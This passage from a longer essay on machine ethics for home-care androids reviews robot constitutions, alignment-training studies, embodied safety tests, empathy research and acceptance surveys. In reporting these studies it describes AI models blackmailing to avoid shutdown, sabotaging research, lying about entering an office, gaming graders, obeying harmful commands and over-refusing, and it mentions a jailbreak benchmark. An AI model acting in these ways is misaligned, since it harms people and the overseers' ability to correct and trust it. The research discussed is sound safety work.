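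The best-known document of this kind is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, say it is 20,000 words long and discuss its use in both supervised learning (steps 2 to 4) and reinforcement learning. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on Claude's character but warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

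A principle learned in training stays in the model even if an installer deletes the prompt, and the android doesn't have to spend time processing it. But the company has to train the model further to correct it, and nobody can inspect the network to confirm that the model learned it. Rules in a prompt are easy to check, though the model may not follow them.

### How Google DeepMind generated rules for robots

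Sermanet and colleagues studied constitutions in the prompt. They were interested in what they call semantic safety, the common-sense limits that nobody could list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. Few photographs show a robot about to do such things, and staging them would be dangerous, so the team made the scenes artificially:

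1. They took ordinary frames from videos of homes and offices, filmed by robots and by people wearing head-mounted cameras.
2. A model that reads text and images proposed a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw.
3. An image generator made the change.
4. The first model invented several contexts for the new picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each. "Grab the chainsaw" may suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler.
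5. In the same step, it wrote rules that would prevent the bad outcomes. One was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

This produced thousands of rules, along with test questions for the ASIMOV benchmark. The team added questions based on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, as well as ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction. In each question, the model reads a context and an instruction and decides whether the instruction is undesirable.

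The collection contains about 2.9 million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 of them. Of these, 789 belong to a set built on just 50 edited images and contexts. Many instructions in that set are plainly good or bad without the picture, so the team also wrote 159 whose answer depends on what the camera shows, such as "place finger under this". People labelled none of those 159. The scores therefore measure whether a model understands a described danger more than whether it can see one.

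To turn rules into a constitution, the team could pick some at random, have a model summarise them, or merge them one at a time, leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with an earlier rule. They then tried automatic amendment, in which a model invents a situation where following a rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats. Asimov's First Law, for example, would stop a robot surgeon from cutting a patient, so the amended law lets the robot minimise harm instead of avoiding it altogether.

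### Short, long, human-written and generated constitutions

The team compared 339 constitutions with Gemini 1.5 Pro, testing each in two ways. In the normal test, the model judged whether an instruction broke the constitution. In the other test, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly. Good answers under this prompt probably came from the constitution, not from the model's own sense of right and wrong. The table shows how often the model agreed with people.

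| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Modern Hippocratic oath | 1,860 | 85.6% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Nine principles from Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| "Good Person", two lines, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
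| 32 rules from images | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The study's headline result, the 84.3 per cent in the last row, is an average of the two tests. In the normal test, the model scored 87.7 per cent with the same constitution, only about four points more than without one. Even that gap may overstate the constitution's benefit, because without it the model had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was desirable. The model had learned to judge safe behaviour mostly from its training.

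Amendment raised the average for the 32 image-based rules from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. Before amendment, those rules did worse in the normal test than no rules. But amendment doesn't always help, since Asimov's laws lost more than seven points over ten rounds. A human reader would have to check whether each new exception improved the rule or weakened it.

The short constitutions did well while the model's values were sound. "Good Person" had the best normal score in the table but lost more than 27 points when the prompt reversed good and bad, while the longest constitution lost fewer than seven. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules hold up better because the model can apply them without an idea of goodness. A rule against leaving a fenced area means the same thing whether the robot's values are good or bad. For the home-care android, "ring only the people on the patient's list"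 would be specific in this way, but "respect the patient" would depend on the model's idea of respect.

The best constitution is about as long as a short novel, so the android would be slow to read it and few nurses would try to read it. The science-fiction rules came within two points of its average and are one twenty-fourth as long.

Rules drawn from one kind of case did help with another. The team wrote a six-rule constitution using only the edited images, then tried it on the questions from hospital reports. Gemini's agreement with people rose from 89.7 to 94.7 per cent, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6 to 93.2 per cent. People had labelled only 163 of the injury instructions, so Gemini's five-point gain amounts to only about eight of them.

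Live trials showed how a rule can go wrong in a case nobody foresaw. In a video call, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution included a rule to protect fragile items. Another generated rule banned touching door handles without adult supervision. The researchers accept that no constitution is perfect and that a robot needs common sense to interpret one.

Generated rules can also conflict, as the care company's rules about falls and secrets did. One constitution has rules to "communicate any potential issues or concerns to the appropriate personnel" and to respect people's privacy, but doesn't rank them. The model would have to rank them itself, using whatever it had learned in training.

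### Newer versions of the benchmark

Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, and Google DeepMind has since extended the benchmark. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues present ASIMOV-2.0, which tests practical knowledge, such as whether a box is too heavy to lift or whether to hand a child a hot cup of coffee. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands, reports impossible tasks and asks a person for help. The android should probably ask for help with the fall.

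The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out with Gemini Robotics 2.5 and consists of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82 per cent. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) also reports the higher score, which 凤凰网 notes is not the new robot model's.

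The 84.3 per cent figure measures agreement with people about many kinds of instruction, while the 99.5 per cent figure measures resistance to trickery, so the difference between them doesn't show an improvement. An android that never fell for a disguised request could still misjudge an honest one from a frightened patient.

### Training with reasons

The most direct comparison of principles and examples comes from language models without bodies. Anthropic had found that, in fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each misbehaved in three fictional tests, one each for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

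The team first trained the model on cases like those in the test. Claude generated thousands of dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and the team kept only the answers in which the AI declined to use them. This training reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent.

Next, the team changed the answers by instructing Claude, as it wrote them, to think carefully about honesty, rules and human authority. They removed this instruction from the prompt before training but kept the answers, which contained more ethical reasoning because of it.

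| Training data | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right behaviour with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

In the data for the last row, a person, not the AI, faced the dilemma, and Claude only gave advice. None of the examples showed Claude blackmailing anyone or refusing an order, yet training on them improved its behaviour in tests where the AI itself had to act. This data worked as well as the largest set of cases similar to the tests, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on it also did better on a separate, automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour.

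Those advice examples depended heavily on the constitution. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant section. With the unrewritten drafts, misbehaviour was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training. It is difficult to say exactly what helped, because the rewritten answers gave better reasons but were probably also better in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues believe the reasons matter more than the actions, and the results fit that view but don't quite isolate the effect of the reasons.

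They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, before any practice in conversation. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though neither the constitution nor the stories dealt with the test scenarios. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had not merely memorised it.

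Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show why the documents might help. They gave models synthetic documents about a written specification of values, then trained them on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification they had read about beforehand. This is possible because an example is usually consistent with several principles. An android shown a nurse keeping a patient's secret might learn to protect privacy, to avoid family quarrels, or to make fewer phone calls. All three would produce the same behaviour until the woman fell. With a written explanation, the android can learn which principle the example is meant to teach.

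### How far the lessons carry

In the same work, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like the test, had a blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Sonnet 4.5's training had mostly improved its test score. Kutasov and colleagues regard this as risky because developers lose a way to detect the problem while much of it remains.

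Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" A company that bought such a model and sold its android as "Rosie" would need to test the model under that name.

The original fault arose because safety training did not carry over to a new situation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, which was not enough once the model could use tools to read and send email. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped somewhat, even though the model never needed to use them there. Variety in the training examples seems to help whether or not the examples come with principles.

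All this evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards. An android could therefore learn good reasons for honesty but also learn to please its grader, like the late version of o3.

### What this means for theory and standards

These results favour examples with reasons over examples alone. This gives some support to the top-down side, since it suggests that a machine benefits from knowing why an act is right. But a reason doesn't have to come from an ethical theory, and an answer can explain why blackmail is wrong without settling whether consequences or duties come first. Nobody derived Claude's decisions from Bentham's calculus or Kant's categorical imperative.

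Constitutional training is still mostly bottom-up by Wallach and colleagues' definition. The constitution helps to choose and rewrite the training examples, but the trained model doesn't need to consult it when it acts. Putting the constitution in the prompt is closer to a hybrid, because the model consults it when it decides. Google DeepMind's generated rules also mix the two approaches. The team call their method bottom-up because the rules come from cases, but a robot then applies them as stated principles.

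Sonnet 4.5 is more of a concern for bottom-up designers. If they train the android on the standard it has to meet, it may meet the standard and learn little else. They would do better to train it on varied cases with good explanations and use the standard only for testing. For the medicine round, they might train the model to advise nurses and relatives about difficult patients and explain its advice, then test how it responds when a patient refuses medicine. If this training helped it handle a refusal, the company would have more reason to expect it to handle a fall.

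### From text to a body

What a model learns may carry over from one conversation to another but still fail when the model controls a machine. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested this in December with five current Claude models and six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when they read about a situation, but did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situation. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

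The researchers designed these scenarios to expose failures, so nobody should expect the same failure rates in real homes. The failures are still informative because the models gave the right answers in text but often did not understand their surroundings. A principle about children and knives can't help a robot that hasn't noticed the child. An android that understands confidentiality could likewise reveal the fall because it didn't see the daughter standing in the doorway.

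Poor perception does not explain every failure, however. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. It therefore had enough information to be honest.

Tests with real machines suggest the same thing. In September 2026, the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, in which three models controlled pairs of robot arms. The tasks included stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals (Downing, 2026, *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*). There were only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, and 20 of them came from one model refusing one task (Popular AI, 2026, *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*). Obeying the request to stab a doll is not clearly wrong, since it hurts nobody, but the concentration of refusals in a single task suggests that the model had learned to avoid one kind of request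 without applying the same caution to the others.

The woman's fall is most like situations outside the robot's task. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, told models to use a simulated robot, which had a gun, to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and carried on with the delivery. When a man was beating a worker, Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

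The second case is harder to judge than the first, since some people would defend shooting a violent attacker. Still, the models behaved very differently on the same task, presumably because their developers had trained them differently. The experiment does not show whether principles or examples made three of them safer.

Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford think efforts to align AI with human values are falling dangerously short in robots, according to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). Repeating the comparison in *Teaching Claude Why* with a robot would settle the question for androids, but nobody has yet published such an experiment. One copy of the robot would learn from nurses' actions alone, and another from the same actions with the reasons for them. Both would then be tested in an unfamiliar room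 on how they handle a refusal, a fall and a secret.

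## Does an android need emotion and empathy?

An android that can't tell when a patient is ashamed can make little use of good reasons for keeping her secret. Recognizing shame is one kind of empathy, but empathy can also mean kindness or sharing someone's feelings, and a machine could have one of these without the others.

### Recognising, responding and feeling

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes three components of empathy. Perspective taking is understanding what someone else thinks or feels. Experience sharing is feeling some of what they feel. Empathic concern, or compassion, is an emotional response to another person's situation together with a motivation to reduce their suffering. A machine might act compassionately without feeling any emotion, so for androids it is more useful to separate recognising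 what someone feels, responding in a caring way, and sharing the feeling.

Engineers can already build much of the first ability. Rosalind Picard's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has worked for decades on computers that detect emotion, and a language model can infer shame from "please don't tell my daughter". But when an emotion is uncommon, a detector's false alarms can easily outnumber its correct ones. Suppose the woman is frightened on one morning in 20, and the android detects fear on 90 per cent of those mornings but also, wrongly, on 10 per cent of the others. In 1,000 mornings it would detect fear correctly 45 times and wrongly 95 times. It should therefore ask her whether something is the matter before it acts on its reading.

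Language models can also write caring replies, which people often rate above doctors' replies. Behaving in a caring way is harder, because it includes noticing when someone wants to be left alone. Nobody knows how to build a machine that has feelings, or how to check whether a machine has them.

### The job decides which faculties a machine needs

Wallach and colleagues list seven supra-rational faculties and social mechanisms: emotions, a theory of mind, sociability, empathy, an understanding of what symbols mean, an embodied relationship with the environment, and consciousness. They leave the list open. They think a machine with a tightly constrained job may need none of these faculties, while one that deals with people socially will need several.

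According to Wallach, a financial system could calculate net welfare without emotional intelligence, but a service robot in a home or hospital has to read people's emotions. In a talk, Wallach (2007) gave the example of a robot caring for elderly people, which must recognise confusion on their faces. He expected many early systems would need to discern emotions but not to have them. He also argued that some moral reasoning requires a body, though a system that runs driverless trains might not need one.

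Whether an android needs to understand emotion depends more on the particular decision than on the industry. A program that rebalances a pension fund doesn't need to understand fear, but one that phones a widow to recommend moving her savings probably does.

Wallach sees an advantage in machines without emotions. Social codes often exist to restrain feelings that make people inconsiderate, and such machines wouldn't have those feelings.

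### The case that feeling is necessary

The neurologist Antonio Damasio provided the best-known evidence that people need emotion to make decisions. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described patients whose brain damage had blunted their emotions but left their intelligence largely intact. They reasoned well in tests but made disastrous choices in their own lives. One spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible appointment dates. Damasio proposed that people normally feel that some options are bad before they start to reason, so they have only a few left to think about.

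Emotion may help people with the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding which effects to consider. Wallach suggests that emotion may be "the lattice upon which our capacity to reason has been built". But Damasio's patients show how human brains narrow their options, and a machine might do it another way, perhaps by representing feelings as numbers, as LIDA does.

In *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, Steve Torrance sets out what he calls the Organic view. On this view, a machine might recognise that people can suffer and work out how its actions would affect them, but moral agency also requires "empathic rationality", in which identifying with other people's experiences is part of making the decision. A being without experiences cannot do this. The view also holds that sentience requires a biological kind of self-organisation and self-maintenance, so humanoids that run on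 current kinds of computer are unlikely to be sentient. Torrance allows that the view may be wrong but wants machine ethicists to take it seriously.

On this view, the home-care android could know that humiliation is bad the way it knows that 39°C is a fever, without understanding what is bad about humiliation. *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?* (DeBaets, 2014) also requires empathy for moral agency in robots, but specifies "empathy in action", which sounds closer to a caring response than to a shared feeling.

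### Deciding without feeling

Wallach and colleagues accept that machines without empathy may respond badly to some moral challenges, but deny that every moral challenge requires empathy. The android doesn't need it to record a refusal honestly, or to call only the people on the woman's list. Wallach and colleagues write that if the Organic view is correct, silicon-based machines will never get beyond "deductive empathy", which presumably means working out what someone feels from the evidence. Deductive empathy might still be enough for most of the medicine round.

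They give consciousness a wider role than empathy. In LIDA's functional sense, consciousness determines what the system attends to, so it plays a part in every decision. A driver's attention, for example, goes to the road, then to the radio once the road needs no response, then back to the road. A new or unclear situation holds attention for longer.

Wallach thinks consciousness may have evolved partly to deal with unclear situations. Suppose an animal feeding its young sees a predator too far away to trigger flight. If it keeps watching, it may notice that the predator has just eaten, and go back to feeding them. Wallach counts this as an early kind of moral decision because the animal has to assign value to uncertain information. That stretches the word "moral", but the comparison with the android is useful. The woman's fall fits none of the android's routines, so it has to consider her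 dizziness, shame and daughter together before acting.

This account explains what attention does in a decision but not why attention would have to feel like anything. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that some moral decisions may need felt experience that their model doesn't capture.

Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that even a full moral agent could lack felt experience. To know its obligations, an agent has to know that pain is bad, that people in pain want it to stop, and how pain affects what they do, but not what pain feels like. People already make moral judgements about experiences they can't share. For example, they can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they can't imagine what its suffering is like.

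The usual counterexample is psychopaths, who are good at recognising what others feel but share little of it. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola concludes that moral agency requires shared feeling. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that other deficits, such as poor self-government, may explain their behaviour. Another objection is that everyone in Semler's examples has felt some pleasure and pain, and that this minimum may be necessary. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the argument is partly speculative.

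Semler's first reply may successfully defend the definition of moral agency, but it should worry a manufacturer. If a psychopath is a moral agent who behaves badly, an android with the same abilities might behave badly too. Recognising shame helps a manipulative carer as much as a kind one, but they have different aims. Semler thinks an agent without feelings could still desire other people's welfare. But training might instead produce an android that pursues high marks, as the late version of o3 seems to have done. I think pursuing the wrong aim is a more urgent problem than lacking feelings, and designers can at least test for it.

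There is also a moral reason not to give an android feelings, even if engineers learn how. In *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, Torrance (2014) imagines a robot gardener that shows distress when its owner mistreats it. He argues that whether the robot suffers is a fact that doesn't depend on what society believes, and that its moral status depends partly on that fact. An android that really shared its patients' fear would suffer every working day, and its makers would owe it some protection.

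### How empathic people find robots

Experiments can measure how much empathy people think a robot has, but they can't show whether it feels anything. The results with robots have been mixed.

Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, asked 60 people to talk with either a Pepper robot or a voice chatbot about a fictional young woman in financial difficulty. Both used GPT-4o, with instructions to sound either empathetic or neutral. Perceived empathy averaged 25.3 for the empathetic robot and 25.7 for the neutral one, and 24.1 for the empathetic chatbot and 24.8 for the neutral one. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the empathetic tone did not significantly change how many hours people offered to volunteer for the woman. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed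 a modest effect. The researchers also suspect that the empathetic cues were too subtle.

A NAO robot had more success in *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025). The robot interviewed people about their study habits and either aligned itself with their emotions or kept its expressions neutral. People found the aligned robot more empathic, including on measures of understanding and trust. Adjusting to the person may work better than a generally warm tone, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this.

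*A Robot That Listens* (2025) compared three robots. One gave short signals of attention while people talked, another also practised active listening, and the third did neither. People considered the second robot the best listener, and they disclosed more information and deeper feelings to it. But they did not find it significantly more empathic, and they rated their closeness to the robots at only about 2 out of 7. People may therefore confide in an android without thinking it cares about them.

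In *Social Robots as Social Proxies for Fostering Connection and Empathy Towards Humanity* (2025), people who found a robot more empathic also tended to gain more in social connection, with a correlation of 0.34, though either could have caused the other. Participants liked having a listener that didn't judge them and remembered earlier sessions, but disliked the robot's repeated questions and unnatural gestures.

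### What happens when people know the source

Larger experiments have used written replies, which let researchers vary the actual author and the stated author separately. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) used 65 patient questions from a public forum, each with one answer from a doctor and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 Americans read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5. The researchers told some participants who had really written the answer and misled the others.

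| Actual author | Readers told it was a doctor | Readers told it was a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Ratings fell by about a third of a point when readers knew that a chatbot had written the answer. But ChatGPT's answers still scored 0.72 points higher than the doctors' when readers knew who had written each one. Trust followed the same pattern. The result partly reflects how busy the doctors were, since independent coders judged their answers far more hurried than ChatGPT's.

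The result also has a weakness. After the researchers excluded anyone who misremembered the supposed author, the groups told it was a doctor were about twice as large as those told it was a chatbot. Perhaps many readers didn't believe the chatbot label, in which case those who remained in the chatbot groups may not be typical.

In each trial, Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine an event, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, and to pick a reply from a human or from ChatGPT, knowing which was which. Participants chose the human 57 per cent of the time in the first study, 58 per cent in the second and 62 per cent in the third. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, by about 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the first two studies, where students had written the human replies. With better human replies, some written by trained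 crisis responders, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points.

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), which covers nine studies and 6,282 people, helps explain this. People valued replies less even if they only suspected that AI had helped a human write them. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, and people consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. So people seem to mark down a reply labelled as AI most when it expresses the kind of empathy that machines are least likely to have.

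The size of the penalty varies between experiments. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which people who were correctly told whether a reply came from a human or an AI felt equally heard in both cases. These experiments used written replies, not a machine at a sick person's bedside, so although their samples are larger, they are weaker evidence about androids than the robot studies.

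### Whether displayed empathy deceives

Some critics call a machine's expressions of empathy deceptive because it has no feelings to express. Wenger and colleagues also describe the reply that it matters more whether recipients feel comforted and cared for than whether the empathy is real. A machine doesn't get tired of listening, and it can comfort people who have nobody else to talk to.

As it stands, this reply would also justify a confidence trick, since the victim may feel cared for until the money disappears. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), people got more pleasure from a robot that playfully tricked them as it handed something over than from one that handed it over directly, but they had less trust in the first robot's ethics, transparency and benevolence. The trick had nothing to do with emotion, but the result shows that pleasure is a poor measure of whether a robot is treating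 someone well.

The reply is much better if the android discloses what it is. A printed sympathy card deceives nobody, because everyone knows that a card has no feelings. Disclosure may also do a company little harm, since ChatGPT's answers still scored well when they were openly labelled. The android's wording matters too. It can say "That sounds frightening. Shall I ring the nurse?" without claiming to feel anything. "I feel how frightened you are" claims a feeling that the android probably doesn't have, and *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* suggests that people discount such claims from machines anyway.

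Disclosure is not a complete answer, however. The organisers of the Stresa workshop expected people to respond to androids largely subconsciously, even when they knew they were androids. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* mentions research in which people benefited from sharing their feelings for 25 minutes, whether they believed they were talking to a human or an AI. If the benefits don't depend on that belief, the risks may not either. A patient with dementia may also forget what a salesperson told her family, so the android would have to avoid false claims in every conversation.

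### Empathy on the medicine round

When the woman says that the tablets make her dizzy and that she fell, the android has to recognise that she is frightened and ashamed. It should then stop pressing her, ask whether the nurse may know about the dizziness, and explain why that matters. It could do all this without sharing her fear. The woman would have received decent care, though Torrance could still deny that the android was acting as a moral agent.

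Recognizing the woman's emotions would also let the android say, "Think how upset your daughter would be if you fell again." That might persuade the woman to take the tablet, and an android whose goal was an empty pill box could learn to say it. A company could therefore allow the android to use its reading of her emotions to slow down, ask a question or stop, but not to change her mind. Inspectors could check the transcripts for breaches of this rule.

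An android's warmth can also put people's privacy at risk. If active listening draws out more of their feelings, a sympathetic android will hear more secrets than a blunt one, so it should tell them what it would pass on before they confide in it.

After the fall, she may want comfort as well as advice. In Wenger and colleagues' experiments, people chose a human more often than an AI, so the android should offer to ring someone she likes. But they chose the AI in about four trials out of ten, and a woman who is ashamed of falling may prefer a listener that won't think less of her. The android can ask her which she wants.

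## What makes people accept an android's moral behaviour?

The woman could also decide that she doesn't want the android in her home. Under the acceptance condition, people will accept an android only if it respects human norms and values. A salesperson might also take the condition to mean that such respect is enough, so that a well-behaved android will find buyers. The words "human norms" also suggest that people will hold an android to the norms they apply to one another. Each of these claims could be true or false independently of the others.

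Suppose a company puts respectful androids into 100 homes and pushy ones into another 100, where they nag patients who have refused. After a year, 80 households have kept the respectful android and 50 the pushy one. Respect seems to help, but it is neither necessary, since 50 households kept a pushy android, nor sufficient, since 20 returned a respectful one. Researchers have not run this trial. Most of them compare average ratings of imaginary or briefly seen robots, so they can show that respect helps, but they can hardly show that people will reject an android that lacks it.

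### What a robot loses by behaving badly

Kegel and Stock-Homburg (2023), in *Customer Responses to (Im)Moral Behavior of Service Robots*, ran four online experiments about shopping, with a humanoid robot and an android. Whether the robot behaved morally affected how much customers trusted it and how concerned they were about its ethics. Soderlund (2023), in *Service robots and artificial morality*, found that people thought less of a humanoid robot when it violated someone's privacy. The home-care android would violate someone's privacy if it told the daughter about the fall.

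However, people are more forgiving of robots than of human staff. In the experiments in *Good Robot, Bad Robot*, customers marked human staff down more than robots for breaking a norm, and were angrier with a person than with a robot when the service failed. They also gave human staff more credit for following a norm. The article calls this a "black sheep effect", in which people judge members of their own group more harshly for letting the group down. If the effect extends to care, a nurse who revealed the fall would face more anger than an android that did the same. A company would also gain less from a considerate android than an agency gains from considerate nurses.

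Customers may also put up with bad behaviour if they get something in return. Kegel's 2025 dissertation examines the trade-off between a service robot's morality and its efficiency, using field experiments and interviews with customers in a shop and in personal services. Kegel studied how customers' preference for a moral or an efficient robot depends on their involvement with the product, meaning how much the purchase matters to them. A laboratory study also compared what people had expected of a robot's morality with what they got. On this approach, people who expected more of the robot can be less pleased with the same behaviour.

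A family that relies on an android to give an elderly parent their tablets on time might tolerate some nagging, so respect for norms is probably not strictly necessary for acceptance. There is good support, however, for the claim that it usually makes a robot more welcome.

### The same good decision from a doctor and a computer

The evidence gives less support to the claim that respect is sufficient. Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), asked Americans and Canadians how acceptable it was for either a person or a computer to make various moral decisions, with each participant reading about only one of the two. In the medical story, a child who has been hit by a car will probably be paralysed. An operation could cure him but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. The table gives average ratings from 1 (least acceptable)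 to 5 (most acceptable).

| Decision | Human | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| To operate, and the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| To operate, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| To fire a missile at a terrorist (successes and failures combined) | 3.53 | 1.90 |

Even when the operation succeeded, people found it less acceptable for the computer to have made the decision than for the doctor to have made the same one. Good decisions are therefore not always enough for people to accept a machine as a decision-maker.

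Someone could defend the claim by saying that the computer broke a norm against machines making such decisions. But then an android that respected every norm about secrets and consent would still break this one whenever it decided anything important. The claim would be true only because it counted people's refusal to accept the machine as one of the norms.

Bigman and Gray think the aversion arises partly because people don't believe machines have complete minds. In the parole study, participants gave the computer 2.73 out of 5 for abilities such as planning and thinking, and only 1.20 for abilities such as feeling fear and compassion. The human committee got 3.88 and 3.70. Statistically, these differences accounted for much of the gap in acceptability. This doesn't prove the differences caused the gap, since people who dislike the idea of a computer granting parole may also be less willing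 to believe it has a mind.

In one experiment, a medical computer spoke expressively and said it could feel emotions. People thought it slightly more able to feel, but its acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which was not a significant increase. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings may have unsettled people enough to cancel any benefit. The result is discouraging for android companies that hope to win trust with a warm voice.

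People were much more accepting when a person made the final decision. Out of 100 people, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and only four wanted to leave the decision to the computer. Most people would therefore probably prefer an android that tells a nurse what it has noticed over one that decides whether to report a fall.

Participants gave their opinions on life-and-death decisions by computers without bodies, and did so before chatbots became a common source of advice. People are more willing to let computers make a kind of decision if they already know of computers doing it, so the aversion may be weaker now. It may be weaker still for a decision like whether to offer a tablet again after lunch.

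### Whether people judge robots by human norms

In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues tested whether people judge robots and humans by the same norms, and so expect the same choice from both. They ran two online experiments with 316 participants in total. In the story, a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will crash, killing them all. A repairman, or in another version an advanced repair robot, can switch the train onto a side track, where it will kill one miner instead. Participants judged what the repairman or robot should do and how much blame he or it deserved for the choice.

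People more strongly expected the robot than the man to sacrifice the one miner. When the train crashed because nobody had switched it, they blamed the robot more than the man. They blamed the man more for switching the train than for doing nothing, although they generally thought he was permitted to switch it.

This counts against the claim about human norms because the difference in blame depended on the choice. If people simply considered robots less responsible, they would have blamed the robot less whatever it did. They may have applied the same norm to both but excused only the man for freezing, because they could imagine how it would feel to kill someone. But people also had different expectations about what each should do, and the excuse doesn't explain that so easily.

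Later evidence is less clear. Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021), in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, asked 398 people online to rate how moral a decision was in four similar dilemmas. Participants rated refusing to sacrifice someone about 1.1 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than sacrificing one person to save several. This preference did not differ significantly between decisions made by a man and those made by any of three robots. Rating a decision's morality isn't the same as assigning blame for it, so the two results can both be right. Still, the mining story isn't enough for a designer to conclude that the public wants utilitarian robots.

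In an experiment closer to the medicine round, Laakasuo and other colleagues described a doctor who orders a nurse to forcibly medicate an unwilling patient. People preferred a nurse who respected the patient's refusal. According to the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines*, people may also find disobedience that protects a patient's autonomy more acceptable from a robot than from a human. If that is right, the public may want an android to be stricter about consent than the nurses it works with.

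People seem to judge robots in some of the ways they judge other people. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people tend to call a harmful side effect of someone's decision intentional, but not a helpful one. Kegel found that people's judgements of a robot's intentions in an office setting also depended on whether the side effects of its decision were good or bad. Suppose the android rings the daughter only to get the woman some help. The family may think it meant to cause trouble if the call starts a quarrel, but give it no credit if the call brings them closer.

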